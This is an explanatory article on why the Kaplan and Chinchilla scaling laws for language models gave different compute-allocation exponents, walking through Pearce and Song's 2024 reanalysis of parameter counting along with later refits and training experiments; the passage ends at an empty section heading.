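# Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws disagreed: Pearce and Song's 2024 reanalysis

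## The two scaling laws and how they disagreed

Scaling laws for language models are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computation used in training. Developers use them to plan very large models, which usually cost too much to train more than once. They train many small models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate.

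Researchers can use such a formula to decide how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that most of any increase in the budget should go into a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model and text should grow in equal proportion. These are usually called the Kaplan study and the Chinchilla study, the latter after a model that the DeepMind group trained to test its result. Both groups trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to predict the next piece of text, so one would expect their answers to agree. Pearce and Song offered a mostly arithmetical explanation of why they did not in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling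 Laws* (2024).

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Kaplan models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the Chinchilla models had one of 32,000. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training gradually adjusts them so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probability. The number of parameters is usually written N, and the number of training tokens D.

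The loss measures the average error in these predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. At a loss of 3 nats, the right token typically gets a probability of around one in twenty. No model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable. The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data is called the irreducible loss.

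Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. It is approximately 6ND for a transformer with N parameters trained on D tokens. Nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so passing a token forward through the network takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. The formula ignores some of the operations in attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two never differed by more than 10 per cent.

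With C fixed, doubling N means halving D. A model that is too small cannot make use of all the text, and a model that is too large gets too little of it. The compute-optimal size is between these extremes and gives the lowest loss for that budget. Both groups described how this size grows with the budget by a power law, N ∝ C^a, where a is the allocation exponent. Taking logarithms gives log N = a log C + constant, so on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the power law is a straight line with slope a. For example, if the optimal model grows tenfold while compute grows a hundredfold, a is 0.5. Because N times D has to equal C/6, the optimal number of tokens grows as D ∝ C^(1−a).

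### Embeddings and the head

It matters a good deal which parameters are counted in N. A transformer calculates with vectors, which are lists of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. It first looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of v tokens requires v × d parameters. Some models, including the Kaplan models, have a second, smaller table with a row for each position in the text. The final layer, called the head, turns the model's last internal vector into a score for each vocabulary token. The head also requires v × d parameters, though some models reuse the embedding table for it. Both the embedding table and the head grow with the vocabulary, but looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, while the head performs a full matrix multiplication for every token.

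In the standard Kaplan design, each layer between the two has about 12 × d² parameters. Because this number grows with the square of the width, d, the layers outgrow the embedding tables as models get wider. In the Kaplan study, a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.6 million in its embedding tables, so the tables hold 94 per cent of the total. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the layers have about 1.5 billion parameters and the tables have 82 million, or 5 per cent of the total.

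### The Kaplan study

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging in size from 768 non-embedding parameters (those outside the embedding tables) to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They left embeddings out of the count because models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when they plotted loss against total parameters. When they counted only non-embedding parameters, nearly all the models fell on a single curve. The exceptions had fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. They took this to suggest that the embedding table could be smaller without harming the model.

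This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it came from models trained almost to convergence, where the amount of compute used is not a factor. The group then used the same parameter count to study how to allocate a compute budget. They used it both for model size, N, and for the N in the compute estimate 6ND, so their compute totals left out the output head's computation as well as the embeddings.

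Kaplan and colleagues found the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. This size grew as compute to the power 0.88, which Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) list as the study's raw result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. The better-known exponent of 0.73 comes from a correction for batch size.

The batch size is the number of tokens that the model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. A larger batch gives a more reliable direction for each adjustment, but beyond a critical batch size the extra tokens add little, and most of the computation on them goes to waste. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size depends on the loss: it is small while the loss is high and grows as the loss falls. Most of their runs had used one fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, which was far too large for the weakest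 models. They therefore estimated how much compute each result would have needed with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

Here B is the batch size they used and B_crit is the critical batch size. With their fitted values, the correction divides the compute by about 14 at a loss of 6 nats, but only by about 1.5 at a loss of 3 nats. On the log-log plot, this moves the points for small models far to the left and barely moves those for large models, so the slope of the line through them drops from 0.88 to 0.73.

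An exponent of 0.73 for model size leaves 0.27 for data. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan's group wrote. According to Porian and colleagues, the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By early 2022, the largest model of this kind had 530 billion parameters but was trained on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3.

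### The Chinchilla study

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters, counting embeddings. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the Kaplan runs used models with fewer than 100 million.

They estimated the allocation exponent in three ways, and every estimate was far below 0.73. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the minimum of the curve of loss against size, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss in terms of N and D to the final results of all these runs and solved it for the best N, which gave 0.46. When they resampled their data to gauge the uncertainty, the ranges for all three methods lay between 0.45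 and 0.54. On two other datasets, the second method gave 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code.

If a is one half, N and D grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. The first method's projections put that ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter: 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for a model of 1 trillion. This rule of thumb is probably the study's best-known result, but it is somewhat uncertain, because the third method, with its slightly lower exponent, implies 27 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 94 for the larger. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule is meant only to minimize training loss for a fixed training budget, and developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a smaller one for much longer.

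Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two laws directly. For a budget of 10^21 operations, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the Kaplan law and 2.86 billion under their own first method. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They then repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using DeepMind's existing model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. After this, it is hard to dispute that their rule was better for large models. It was less clear why the Kaplan study had reached a different one, although Hoffmann and colleagues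 suspected its learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each parameter adjustment changes during training.

### The size of the conflict

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 has a larger effect as compute grows. Suppose a developer has found the best model for some budget and then obtains 1,000 times more compute.

| Rule | Allocation exponent | Growth in parameters | Growth in training tokens |
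|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan study, raw | 0.88 | about 437 times | about 2.3 times |
| Kaplan study, adjusted for batch size | 0.73 | about 155 times | about 6.5 times |
| Chinchilla study | 0.50 | about 32 times | about 32 times |

Suppose a developer starts with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Under the adjusted Kaplan rule, the next model would have about 155 billion parameters and be trained on 129 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would have about 32 billion parameters and be trained on 630 billion tokens. Both runs would use the same amount of compute, but if the Chinchilla rule is right, the first would spend a good part of it on parameters that the model had too little text to use.

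### Pearce and Song's reanalysis

Tim Pearce of Microsoft Research and Jinyeop Song of MIT investigated where the difference came from. Pearce posted the first version of their paper, a short note, on 12 June 2024 and revised it in September and November. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that reviews submissions openly online, published it that November. By then, Pearce and Song had added a second analysis, on how the two studies related loss to compute.

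Pearce and Song argue that much of the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50 arose because Kaplan and colleagues counted only non-embedding parameters and used small models, in which embeddings are a large share of all parameters. Applying Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes to the Chinchilla results gives an exponent close to 0.73, so Pearce and Song conclude that the Chinchilla exponent was right.

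## Deriving Kaplan's exponent from Chinchilla's formula

Pearce and Song took the loss formula that Hoffmann's group had fitted to its own training runs, rewrote it in terms of the parameters that Kaplan's group counted, and calculated the exponent a researcher would have measured on models of Kaplan's sizes. The calculation needs no new runs, though they later trained a few very small models to check it.

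N is the number of non-embedding parameters, and N_T is the total number of parameters. The corresponding compute is C = 6ND and C_T = 6N_T D, where D, the number of training tokens, is the same in both.

### Converting one count into the other

A transformer with l layers and width d has about 12ld² parameters in its layers and (v + h)d in its embedding tables, where v is the size of the vocabulary and h is the number of positions with a learned vector. Suppose that models keep a fixed ratio of width to depth, r = d/l, as they grow. Then l = d/r, and

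N = 12ld² = (12/r)d³

The width therefore grows as the cube root of N, and so do the tables, because their size is proportional to the width. Doubling both width and depth multiplies the parameters in the layers by eight but only doubles the tables. Adding the two parts gives

N_T = N + ωN^(1/3), with ω = (v + h)(r/12)^(1/3)

Kaplan's group did not publish a full list of its models, so the fixed ratio is an assumption. Pearce and Song judged from Kaplan's plots that a ratio of about 40 was sensible. The assumption is fairly safe for most sizes, because Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss when N is fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

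Hoffmann's group published its list of models, so Pearce and Song could fit N_T = N + ωN^δ to it, leaving the exponent δ free. They obtained ω = 47,491 and δ = 0.34, which is close to one third. This ω corresponds to a width of about 39 times the depth. The ratio varies across the listed models from 40 to about 109, and ω calculated separately for each model ranges from roughly 46,000 to 65,000. The largest models have the highest values, but the embedding tables are only about 1 per cent of their total parameters, so the error in ω hardly matters there. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reuses the conversion to correct scaling laws for images and video that an earlier group had fitted to non-embedding counts.

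### Chinchilla's loss formula and its refit

The formula comes from the third of the Chinchilla study's three methods:

L = Nc/N_T^α + Dc/D^β + E

E is the irreducible loss. The first term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the extra loss due to the limited amount of text. Nc, Dc, α, β and E are constants fitted to the training runs.

At fixed compute, a model with 1 per cent more parameters gets about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The change lowers the first term by about α per cent and raises the second by about β per cent. At the best split these two effects cancel, so αNc/N_T^α = βDc/D^β. This makes N_T^α proportional to D^β, and replacing D by C_T/6N_T gives

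N_T ∝ C_T^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the allocation exponent is exactly one half. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained give 0.46, somewhat below the results of their other two methods.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI traced the difference to the fitting. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a published scatter plot. Each dot's position gave a run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and left out five that were trained on very little text for their model size and had unusually high losses.

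The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early because Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which put the errors on the wrong scale for the program. A Chinchilla lead author later confirmed this. The early stop also explains the study's oddly narrow uncertainty range for this exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would take about 600,000 training runs to achieve. Separately, the published text had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

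The faulty constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the Chinchilla model was trained on 20. The refit gives about 20, and its allocation exponent of 0.51 agrees with the other two methods.

| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024), standard error in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Nc | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| Dc | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
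| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |

The refit leaves Dc very uncertain, but the allocation exponent depends only on α and β. Pearce and Song used both sets of constants in the rest of the calculation.

### The local exponent

The next step is to put the conversion into the loss formula. Only the first term changes, because D equals C/6N just as it equals C_T/6N_T:

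L = Nc/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + Dc/(C/6N)^β + E

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, with C fixed, gives the best N for each amount of compute. The result is no longer a power law. On a log-log plot it is a curve, and its slope at any one point is the local exponent, g:

1/g = 1 − (1/β) × (N^(2/3) + ω/9)/(N^(2/3) + ω/3) + ((α + 1)/β) × (N^(2/3) + ω/3)/(N^(2/3) + ω)

With the refitted constants and ω = 47,491, this gives the following values.

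| Non-embedding parameters, N | All parameters, N_T | Share in embeddings | Local exponent, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 10.1 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

For large models, g approaches β/(α+β), the ordinary Chinchilla value of 0.51. For extremely small models, it approaches β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76. Nearly all of such a model's parameters are in its embedding tables, so N_T grows only as the cube root of N, which has the same effect as dividing α by three. As models grow, g first rises from 0.76 to a peak of about 0.98 near N = 2 million, then falls toward 0.51.

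The climb comes from using only non-embedding parameters to calculate compute. At fixed compute, doubling N halves the number of tokens. In a tiny model, however, it raises the total number of parameters by only about 26 per cent, so it lowers the loss much less than a true doubling would. The calculated optimum is therefore a small model trained on a great deal of text, with up to about 20 times as many tokens as it would have if compute included the embeddings. This distortion fades as the layers make up more of the total, and while it fades the best N rises very fast with compute. Optimal tokens increase by only 14 per cent as N grows from 1 million to 10 million, compared with about eightfold as N grows from 1 billion to 10 billion.

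It took both the counting method and the small models together to cause the disagreement. This formula gives an exponent of 0.51 at every model size if all parameters are counted. If embeddings are left out but every model trained has more than a billion parameters, the exponent is at most 0.54.

Kaplan's compute totals also left out the head, even though it uses compute. Among the models that Porian and colleagues trained, ignoring the head understates compute by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest.

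### Fitting one line to the curve

To compare the curve with Kaplan's single exponent, Pearce and Song had to reduce it to one number. It was unclear which model size would represent the Kaplan study, so they imitated the study's procedure instead of reading g off at one size. They took 20 model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from N = 790 to N = 1.58 billion, and used the formula to compute how each model's loss would fall during training. They then found the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its size against the logarithm of compute. The slope was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones.

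Kaplan's group had reported an exponent of 0.73, which is a fairer comparison than its raw figure of 0.88 because the loss formula has no term for batch size. The agreement is impressive, given that α, β, ω and the other constants all come from Chinchilla's models and only the range of sizes comes from Kaplan's study. The poorer set of constants gives the closer match, which is slightly awkward. With the better set, the calculated exponent is 0.05 too high, so the calculation accounts for slightly more than the gap between 0.50 and 0.73.

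The exponent's second decimal place is not very meaningful, because the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on the range it covers. With the refitted constants, the same equations give an average slope of about 0.81 between N = 1 million and 100 million, and 0.54 between 100 million and 10 billion. Over the model sizes in Chinchilla's list, the slope is about 0.56, so Hoffmann's group would have found an exponent close to one half even if it had left out embedding parameters.

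### Weak points in the calculation

The most obvious difficulty is extrapolation, because Pearce and Song applied the formula to models far smaller than the smallest Chinchilla model, which had 44 million parameters. The formula uses total parameters, so the gap is smaller than the values of N suggest. A model with N = 790 has about 440,000 parameters in total, about a hundredth of Chinchilla's smallest. But the formula was already least accurate near the bottom of its range. Hoffmann and colleagues found larger errors for runs of up to 10^21 operations than for bigger ones, and they chose a fitting method that gave those runs little weight. They also saw that the line of best results bent slightly, so small and large models led to different projections. The form of the equation is also in doubt, since *Skaling* (2026) reports that a law in which model size and data interact extrapolates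 better in most cases than one that adds their effects.

Kaplan's results allow a rough check on the extrapolation. For models trained nearly to convergence on ample text, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as (8.8 × 10^13/N)^0.076, which gives 4.02 nats at N = 1 million and 2.38 at 1 billion. The refitted Chinchilla formula, with the data term removed and N converted to N_T, gives 3.97 and 2.17. The two groups used different text and vocabularies, so the figures need not match exactly. Still, the formula does not seem badly wrong at 1 million, well below the sizes it was fitted to.

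The conversion is harder to defend for the smallest models. If the width is about 40 times the depth, a model with one layer has a width of 40 and about 19,000 non-embedding parameters. Five of the 20 simulated models are smaller than this, so they would need less than one layer, which is impossible. Real models of that size would have to be narrower for their depth. If they had one layer each, their embedding tables would grow as the square root of N, and the local exponent would tend to 0.68 instead of 0.76. This would lower the fitted slope slightly, towards Kaplan's figure.

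The value of ω is also Chinchilla's and reflects a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Kaplan's models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,024 learned positions, which at a ratio of 40 makes ω about 77,000. With this value, the size at which the tables and layers have equal numbers of parameters moves from about 10 million non-embedding parameters to about 21 million. The average slope over Kaplan's whole range rises by about 0.02, which takes it slightly further from 0.73. A full correction would also need new loss constants, since the loss per token depends on how the vocabulary divides up the text. None of these adjustments is large enough to bring the exponent back to one half.

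### Altering Chinchilla's parameter counts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) examined how wrong Chinchilla's parameter counts could be before its conclusions changed. The published list of models gives each model's parameter count alongside its width, depth and other dimensions. When they applied a standard formula to those dimensions, the result differed from the printed count for all 50 models, by 7.4 per cent on average and by as much as 15.2 per cent. A modified formula, which assumes more parameters in the attention layers, reproduced 44 of the 50 printed counts.

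They then repeated Besiroglu's fit with each of the three sets of counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. If every count is wrong by about the same percentage, all the points on a logarithmic plot move sideways by about the same distance, and the slope stays the same. In a separate test, Schaeffer and colleagues multiplied all the counts by a common factor. Almost all of the resulting change in the fit was in Nc, and α barely changed.

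Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters from every model had a much greater effect. The amounts ranged from about 4 million to 40 million in each direction, and the smallest model had 42 million parameters by the standard formula. A shift of that size greatly changes the count for a small model but barely affects the count for a model with 16 billion parameters, so it changes the slope of the fitted line. The fitted α ranged from 0.199 with the largest subtraction to 0.481 with the largest addition, while β showed no trend beyond its margin of error. If β is about 0.37, these values of α correspond to allocation exponents of roughly 0.65 and 0.43.

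This supports Pearce and Song's mechanism, although subtracting a constant only crudely approximates leaving out embeddings. The embedding table grows with the model's width, from about 16 million parameters in Chinchilla's smallest model to 164 million in its largest. Both changes remove a larger share of the parameters from small models, and both raise the allocation exponent. But even subtracting nearly all of the smallest model's parameters did not raise the exponent to 0.73 on Chinchilla's range of sizes.

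## What training experiments show about the causes

The calculation in the previous section shows that leaving out embeddings could have produced Kaplan's exponent, but it is harder to tell whether it did. The two studies also used different training settings and text, and other researchers had already blamed each of these differences for the disagreement.

### Learning-rate schedules and data quality

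Hoffmann's group suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the disagreement. The learning rate, or size of each adjustment, usually rises from near zero during a warmup and then decays, often along a cosine curve. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for all models, with a warmup of 3,000 updates, or about 1.57 billion tokens, and a decay that would end only after 131 billion tokens. A model whose training stops long before the decay ends has a higher loss than it would have reached with a decay fitted to the shorter run. Hoffmann's group showed this effect but, as Porian and colleagues point out, did not show that it alters the exponent. The exponent would change only if the effect shifted the best model size by a larger factor at some compute budgets than at others.

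The Chinese AI company DeepSeek suggested in 2024 that training data might be partly responsible for the disagreement, because cleaner text seemed to favour larger models. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, a public dataset that resembles Kaplan's training text. Even if that figure is right, it accounts for only a third of the gap between Chinchilla's 0.50 and Kaplan's 0.73. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.518 on the same dataset, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens.

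### Five very small models

After doing the calculation, Pearce and Song ran their own test by training five models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters, on 262 million or 524 million tokens of BookCorpus, a collection of books. The models had a context of only 16 tokens, far shorter than usual, though they report that context length did not seem to affect the exponents. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, as in the Kaplan study. A vocabulary this large limits the smallest model to a width of about 16 and puts nearly all of its parameters in the embedding table.

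Pearce and Song found the best model at each level of compute and fitted a line, as in Hoffmann's first method. From the same runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. The 0.74 is close to Kaplan's 0.73 partly by luck, since these models cover only the lower part of Kaplan's range. The 0.49 is more informative because it is close to the Chinchilla value even though the largest of these models is only about a tenth the size of the smallest one that Hoffmann's group trained.

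Pearce and Song then counted all parameters throughout and varied the training. Using a single learning rate for all five models gave an exponent of 0.58. Choosing the best learning rate for each model lowered it to 0.49, and adding a cosine decay over the length of each run lowered it to 0.46. They then trained each model at six different lengths, each with its own decay, as Hoffmann's group had done, and got 0.49. This last change raised the exponent slightly, though it should have lowered it if Hoffmann's explanation were right.

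With only five models, a difference of 0.03 may not mean much. The scheme that gave 0.46 also differs from the Kaplan study, where most of the relevant runs stopped long before the decay had taken effect. The drop from 0.58 to 0.49, which came from tuning the learning rate without any decay, is harder to dismiss.

### Undoing Kaplan's choices one at a time

Porian and colleagues worked at roughly the scale of the Kaplan study, with about 1,000 times as much compute as Pearce and Song. They analysed more than 900 training runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Much as in Hoffmann's second method, they estimated the exponent from the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets. They began with the Kaplan study's batch size, schedule and parameter count, and corrected these step by step on both OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb, a larger collection of web pages.

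| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Optimal tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Head's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned batch size, learning rate and β2, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

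Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except the last, which drops the decay. Comparing the two columns of exponents is also a fair test of the data explanation, because RefinedWeb resembles a dataset that made up about half of Chinchilla's training text. In every row, the two exponents differ by at most 0.03.

The first correction added the head to both model size and compute, which raises both far more for small models than for large ones.

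Kaplan's warmup distorts the results most at small compute budgets. A model learns slowly while its learning rate is still rising. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens, a fifteenth of Kaplan's warmup. It would finish training before its learning rate had risen far, so it does much better with a longer run. But at a fixed budget, more tokens mean fewer parameters, so the best choice for a small budget becomes a very small model trained on a lot of text. At larger budgets, the runs are long enough to get past the warmup. The optimal number of tokens, already inflated at small budgets, therefore grows only slowly, and most of the extra compute goes into parameters. On a log-log plot of optimal model size against compute, the line is too low at small budgets and about where it should be at large ones, so its slope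 is too steep.

Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warmup of as many tokens as it had parameters. They checked this rule on a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. Its final loss varied by less than 0.02 nats for warmups between a quarter and eight times the length the rule set. With a warmup 16 times that length, or about 1.7 billion tokens, the loss rose from 3.53 to 3.59.

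Learning-rate decay had much less effect on the exponent. Hoffmann's group was right that Kaplan's compute-limited runs had no useful decay, because at these budgets it was never optimal to train on more than 10 billion tokens, by which point Kaplan's schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent. But when Porian and colleagues gave every run a decay of the right length, the exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571 on RefinedWeb. A proper decay lowers the loss, but if it does so by similar amounts for all the model sizes near the optimum, the optimal size stays roughly the same. The last set-up reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so the Chinchilla exponent does not depend on decay.

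The remaining factor was tuning. With Kaplan's batch of about 524,000 tokens, the smaller models were updated only a few hundred times in a run of optimal length. Porian and colleagues did 642 training runs on models with up to 221 million parameters to find the best batch size and learning rate for each model size, then extended the trend to larger models. The resulting batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. Gradients are noisier when batches are small, so small batches also required a higher β2, a setting that controls how heavily the training algorithm smooths its running estimate of the size of past gradients.

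All these tuning runs used 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased the settings toward Chinchilla's result. Porian and colleagues used the same runs to estimate the exponent with ideal settings for every ratio of tokens to parameters. It changed by less than 0.032, moving away from Kaplan's value.

### How much the count explains

On RefinedWeb, the exponent fell by a total of 0.34. Counting the head accounts for about 0.13 of this, and the warmup and the tuning for about 0.10 each. On OpenWebText2, counting the head accounts for 0.17 of the 0.35 drop. It was the largest single cause on both datasets, but it explains less than half of each drop. In Pearce and Song's calculation, by contrast, the count and the small models explain the whole gap.

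Much of this difference comes from the two groups' starting points. Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song started from the adjusted figure of 0.73, which already allows for batch size. Porian and colleagues checked that adjustment by keeping their tuned settings but going back to the long warmup and the count without the head, and obtained 0.717. Kaplan's adjustment therefore seems to have been about right, and the remaining gap of roughly 0.22 is due to the count and the warmup together.

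It is not clear how to divide the 0.22 between the parameter count and the warmup. The best models in that last test had roughly 2.5 million to 600 million parameters by Kaplan's count. Over this range, with ω adjusted to these models' vocabulary and shapes, Pearce and Song's formula gives an average slope of about 0.75 from the count alone. The count would then account for the whole difference, although the stepwise runs show that the warmup also matters. The two effects probably overlap, because both make small budgets appear to favour small models with plenty of text, and a run that is already long because of one is less affected by the other. A set of tuned models with a short warmup and Kaplan's count would isolate the effect of the count, but the main results do not include one. Pearce and Song claim only that the count explains much of the gap, and the experiments support that.

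### Which parameters to count

Both groups corrected the same omission but described it differently. Pearce and Song added the embeddings back to the parameter count, while Porian and colleagues added back the head. The Kaplan models used one table as both the embedding table and the head, so the two corrected counts differ only by the small table of position embeddings.

The two rules give different parameter counts for models with separate input and output tables. Pearce and Song would count both tables, because embeddings hold learned structure. They cite studies that split word embeddings into factors with recognizable meanings, and others in which better embeddings allowed models to do arithmetic. Porian and colleagues count the parameters that use compute, so they include the output table (the head) but leave out the input table.

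The second rule is clearly better for estimating compute. If a model has separate tables, multiplying its total parameters by six times the number of tokens counts operations the computer never performs. The total may still be a better measure of what a model can learn, but the evidence Pearce and Song cite shows only that embeddings are useful, not that an extra parameter in the embedding table lowers the loss as much as one in a layer.

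Hoffmann's group was also inconsistent in what it counted. According to Porian and colleagues, its first two methods included the compute of the head and of attention, whereas the third appears to have ignored attention and counted the input embeddings as well. Including attention raises the effective size of the models that Porian and colleagues trained by 10 to 21 per cent, and because this percentage is fairly steady, the exponent hardly changes.

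### Other architectures

In 2026, two groups saw a similar shift in quite different models. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, compared three ways of counting parameters on the same 19 runs. Their models used units that pass on all-or-nothing signals, and a recurrent design instead of attention. The models had between 58 million and 1.04 billion parameters, and the separate embedding table and head made up 15 to 67 per cent of the total. The exponent was 0.748 when the count excluded both, 0.624 when it included only the head, and 0.556 when it included both.

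Since the runs were the same, the difference in how parameters were counted must have caused the shift. The total count gives the exponent closest to 0.50, but this is a weak reason to prefer it. Saunders and colleagues used only four compute budgets, and with two or three of them the exponent for the total count is 0.454 or 0.537. They also appear, from their figures, to have kept the nominal budgets the same under every count, whereas Pearce and Song recalculated compute along with model size. The exponents of 0.748 and Kaplan's 0.73 are therefore less comparable than they seem.

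Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens. When they counted embeddings, the exponents for parameters and tokens were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.94. Without embeddings, the exponents were 0.742 and 0.386. These should add up to 1 but total 1.13 because each comes from a separate fit, so neither is very precise. Still, the shift is large, and it appeared without any change to the learning-rate schedule. It also did not depend on the cube-root relation that Pearce and Song used, because with the number of layers fixed, the parameters in the layers grow as the square of the width, and the embedding table grows as the square root of that number.

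Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that schedules may matter more in deeper models. They also trained some models with maximal update parameterization, a method that adjusts initial values and learning rates to the model's width. With embeddings counted, the exponent for these models was about 0.42. They call this result preliminary, and those runs also had a shorter context and smaller batches. But the result suggests that counting all parameters does not guarantee an exponent of one half.

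### Predicting the loss and dividing the budget

One recent result seems to contradict the others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, where the choice of count ought to matter a great deal. They tried six counts that differed in whether they included attention, the embedding table and the head, and concluded that the choice made little difference.

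They judged each law by how well it predicted the loss of larger models, with up to 268 million parameters, not by its allocation exponent. A law can predict losses well under several ways of counting parameters while giving different advice on how to divide a compute budget. A new count changes each model's size smoothly, and the fitted constants can adjust to offset most of the change, as α did when Schaeffer's group altered Chinchilla's parameter counts. The allocation exponent then changes with α. The spiking models show this even more clearly. Saunders and colleagues report that their three lines fit the data equally well, with an R² of about 0.996, although the slopes range from 0.556 to 0.748. The findings therefore do not really conflict, though exponents for all six counts would test this more directly.

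Lourie and colleagues found that learning-rate decay reduced the error in predicted losses by 98 per cent, but in the stepwise reproduction it changed the allocation exponent by only 0.03.

Lourie and colleagues' results support the earlier experiments on tuning. They drew random combinations of settings such as batch size, learning rate and warmup length, and kept the best results for each model size. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Good settings are much rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore distorts results most for small models, where Kaplan's count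 is also the most misleading. Pearce and Song obtained an exponent of 0.58 with a single learning rate, which suggests that correcting the count alone may not be enough at those sizes.

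## Predicting loss from compute, and the lessons for forecasts

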